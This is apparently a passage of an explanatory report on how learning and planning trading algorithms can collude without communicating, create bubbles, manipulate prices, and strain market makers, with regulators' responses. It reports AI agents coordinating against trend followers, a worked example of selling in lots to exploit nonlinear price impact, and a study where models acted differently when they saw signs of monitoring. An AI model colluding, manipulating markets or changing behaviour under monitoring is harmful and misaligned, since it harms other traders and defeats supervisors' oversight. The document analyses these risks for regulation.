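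In the first set of simulations, the algorithms acted as speculators with private information about an asset's value. Competing speculators trade aggressively on such information and reduce one another's profits. The algorithms often traded less aggressively and earned more, as a cartel would, although they could not communicate.

This happened for two reasons. When there was little random trading in the market, the algorithms learned that aggressive trading would move the price past a certain level and provoke the others to trade aggressively too. When there was a lot of random trading, they gave up on aggressive strategies after a few poor results. Goldstein calls this second pattern "artificial stupidity". Better learning might fix it, but would not remove the first pattern. Both patterns made the market less liquid.

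The second set of simulations added planning. Basic Q-learning reacts to past results, while a planning algorithm also predicts how its actions will change the situations it faces later. Planning makes it easier to find a strategy that looks bad at first, such as overpaying because trend followers will soon pay even more.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few informed speculators, trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited means. When trend following was strong, the planning algorithms learned to create bubbles. After a real increase in the asset's value, they bought together and pushed the price well above that value, then sold together at the trend followers' expense. Goldstein (2026) calls the result a "crash-like reversal" in a slide presentation. The algorithms also created negative bubbles, in which the price drops too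 far and then recovers, much as in a flash crash.

This kind of coordination is hard to sustain. Once a bubble is large, each speculator does best by selling just before the others. If no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who failed to join in. The algorithms overcame both problems, again without communicating, by using rules that depended on the price reaching certain levels.

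Goldstein reports that prices became more volatile and fragile but does not say by how much. He argues that such results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, do not act differently when they are in an experiment. But a simulated market can be unrealistic in other ways. Real speculators face new rivals and changing rules, which could disrupt coordination that takes a long time to learn.

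The argument is also weaker for language models. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, cites tests in which some models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of being monitored. It also cites research in which Q-learning algorithms coordinated better than language models did. Language-model traders may therefore be worse at joint manipulation, even if their similar reasoning leads them to make the same trades by accident.

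A single trader may not need trend followers to profit from pushing a price down. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies markets where price impact is not proportional to the size of a trade. Suppose selling 1m shares lowers the price by $1, but a single trade of 4m moves it by only $2. A trader could sell four lots of 1m, taking the price from $100 to $96 at an average of $98, then buy everything back in one trade at an average of about $97, for a profit of about $1 a share. The paper concludes that learning algorithms can exploit such weaknesses, and that their designers need to choose carefully what to reward.

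### A point at which market makers leave

Market makers could stop these strategies by trading against them, but only while doing so is profitable. In *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, Aldridge (2026) calculates when they would withdraw from one type of crypto market. This market uses a pool of two assets and a pricing formula instead of an order book. If a pool holds 100 coins and $10,000, the price is $100 per coin. The formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so a buyer who adds $100 receives about 0.99 coins, and the price rises to about $102.

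In the simplest version of Aldridge's model, each price change has two parts:

price change = β × (direction of the last change) + news

Here the direction is +1 or −1, and β is positive if trend followers outweigh the traders who bet against the trend. When β is as large as a typical piece of news, a falling price has an 84% chance of falling again, and falls last 6.3 periods on average. When β is equally large but negative, the chance is 16% and falls last 1.2 periods on average. Volatility and trading volume are the same in both markets, so a supervisor would need to check how often consecutive price changes go in the same direction to tell the markets apart.

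Aldridge then adds skilled traders to the model, who can follow the trend, bet against it or stay out. Betting against it always loses money in the model. Following it becomes more profitable as more skilled traders do it, because together they make the trend last longer. In one example, trend followers trade 0.3 units per period and a skilled trader pays 0.20 in fees for each unit bought and later sold. Following the trend earns 0.185 before fees if no other skilled trader does it, and 0.216 if they all do. After fees, a skilled trader who follows the trend alone loses money, but following it becomes profitable once about 21% of skilled traders do so.

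When 15% of simulated learners followed the trend at the start, almost all eventually stopped, but when 40% did, 98% ended up following it. Falls lasted 2.6 periods on average when no skilled traders followed the trend and 3.6 when all of them did.

Market makers shorten the falls. They earn a payment for taking the other side of the trend followers' trades, but lose money if the trend continues. In another example, they earn 0.20 per unit. They all leave at once when the skilled traders following the trend trade more than 0.51 units, or 1.7 times as much as the original trend followers. They return only when the skilled traders' volume drops below 0.21 units. The thresholds differ because trends last longer once the market makers have left, so market making is no longer profitable at some volumes where it was before.

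By Aldridge's formulas, raising the payment from 0.20 to 0.21 would move the point of withdrawal from 0.51 to 0.77. Aldridge therefore recommends paying market makers a rebate and charging fees to traders who accept existing prices. Charging everyone the same fee could discourage skilled traders from following the trend, but would never make betting against it profitable for them.

These thresholds are illustrations, not estimates for a real market. The finding that skilled traders never bet against the trend depends on the model's assumption that the price has no outside value to return to. Aldridge acknowledges that arbitrage with another market could supply the resistance to the trend that the model lacks.

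The available data do not show the effect either. The companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), used hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies from March 2024 to February 2026. Aldridge reports that, over the whole period, a price move in one hour did not make a move in the same direction significantly more likely in the next. This is evidence against constant feedback, but it does not rule out brief episodes. The steepest part of the 10 October 2025 crash lasted about half an hour, which would hardly affect an average over two years of hourly prices.

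### The case that skilled traders steady prices

In the classic opposing argument, Milton Friedman (1953) held that speculators make money by buying when prices are low and selling when they are high, which pushes low prices up and high prices down. Those who do the reverse destabilise the market, but they lose money and eventually have to stop. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1987) open a paper with the remark that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money".

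Much of the evidence from real crashes fits this argument. Investors made money if they bought near the bottom on 6 May 2010 and waited, and their buying helped to end the crash. When a single stock falls, high-frequency traders often buy it.

But the speculators in the first example also sold high and bought low. They profited while driving the price to $94, below the true value of $98, because other people's predictable selling created the low price they bought at. Profit alone therefore does not show that a trader has steadied the market.

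Friedman's supporters could reply that the trend followers will run out of money. That may be true of investors who follow trends by choice, although new ones can replace them. The reply is less convincing for forced liquidation, because lenders require it for their own protection and will keep requiring it even when borrowers lose money.

A better reply is that competition may keep the price from ever reaching $94, because anyone else who knows that the share is worth $98 should buy at $95. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and another piece of information to De Long and colleagues' model, and finds that speculation can either steady or destabilise prices. In some versions with several trading dates, prices overreact only under fairly special assumptions, and then only weakly.

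Friedman's argument is therefore strongest when many buyers have their own estimate of an asset's value and enough money to wait. Prices in Novotny's simulations recovered under a similar condition. Making a fall worse is profitable when automatic selling is large and predictable, and when few buyers of this kind are ready to act.

The same trader can both worsen a fall and help reverse it within minutes. In the first example, the speculators' buying on Tuesday afternoon brings the price back from $94 to $98. Someone who saw only that afternoon's trading records would mistake them for the investors who rescued the market.

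Such a trader's program has no component fault in either of the first two senses, because it runs as written and serves its owner well. Under the replacement test, a more capable version could make the fall deeper. There is little evidence that such trading caused the famous crashes. The official investigations of the 2010 fall and the 2014 rally did not identify a firm that had planned to profit from either. Sarao was later convicted of spoofing, but his orders probably had almost no effect on the 2010 crash. The FCA's finding that high-frequency firms worsened small crashes and profited from them is more relevant, but it does not show that the firms intended to make the moves worse.

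### What supervisors propose

The Bank of England's warnings have become more urgent as AI agents have improved. In a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said AI trading programs might collude or worsen volatility. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that Hall wanted rigorous testing and warned heads of trading that they would be responsible if something went wrong. In a later report, the committee argued that bots might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*.

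Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

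The deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, set out possible responses in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden also suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

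Giving agents public goals would mean requiring competence in the third sense, in which a trader allows for its effect on everyone else. But it would cost their owners money. In the first example, speculators who stopped at the correct price would give up $6m of their $8m profit. A firm that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so a supervisor would have to impose the requirement on every firm and be able to check compliance.

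Breeden also suggested a safeguard like a circuit breaker or kill switch, to limit or stop trading across the market if "faulty AI models" cause a meltdown. A profitable manipulator is not faulty in that sense, although a general halt would stop it too. Brunnermeier doubts that halts would work well against capable agents, which could trigger a pause to shut out rivals or prepare for the auction that follows. A kill switch could also remove the programs that supply most of the market's liquidity. Brunnermeier would instead keep a separate, slower market where people could continue trading if the fast one failed.

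Manipulators are hard to catch because regulators usually look for communication or intent. Goldstein argues that this approach may need to change, since the algorithms in the simulations coordinated without either. Brunnermeier suggests making firms liable for the results of their programs' trading and requiring them to prove that they did not collude. He also recommends auctions that collect orders for a short time and execute them together at unpredictable moments. This would make it harder for algorithms to detect which of them had stopped colluding and punish it.

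Human approval offers limited protection. Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to approve every action, and Brunnermeier points out that someone who does not understand a trade cannot judge whether to allow it. Liability for results avoids that problem, but a fund that sells early in a crash to protect itself and buys back later may make exactly the same trades as one trying to deepen the fall. A rule strict enough to deter the second fund could also punish the first.
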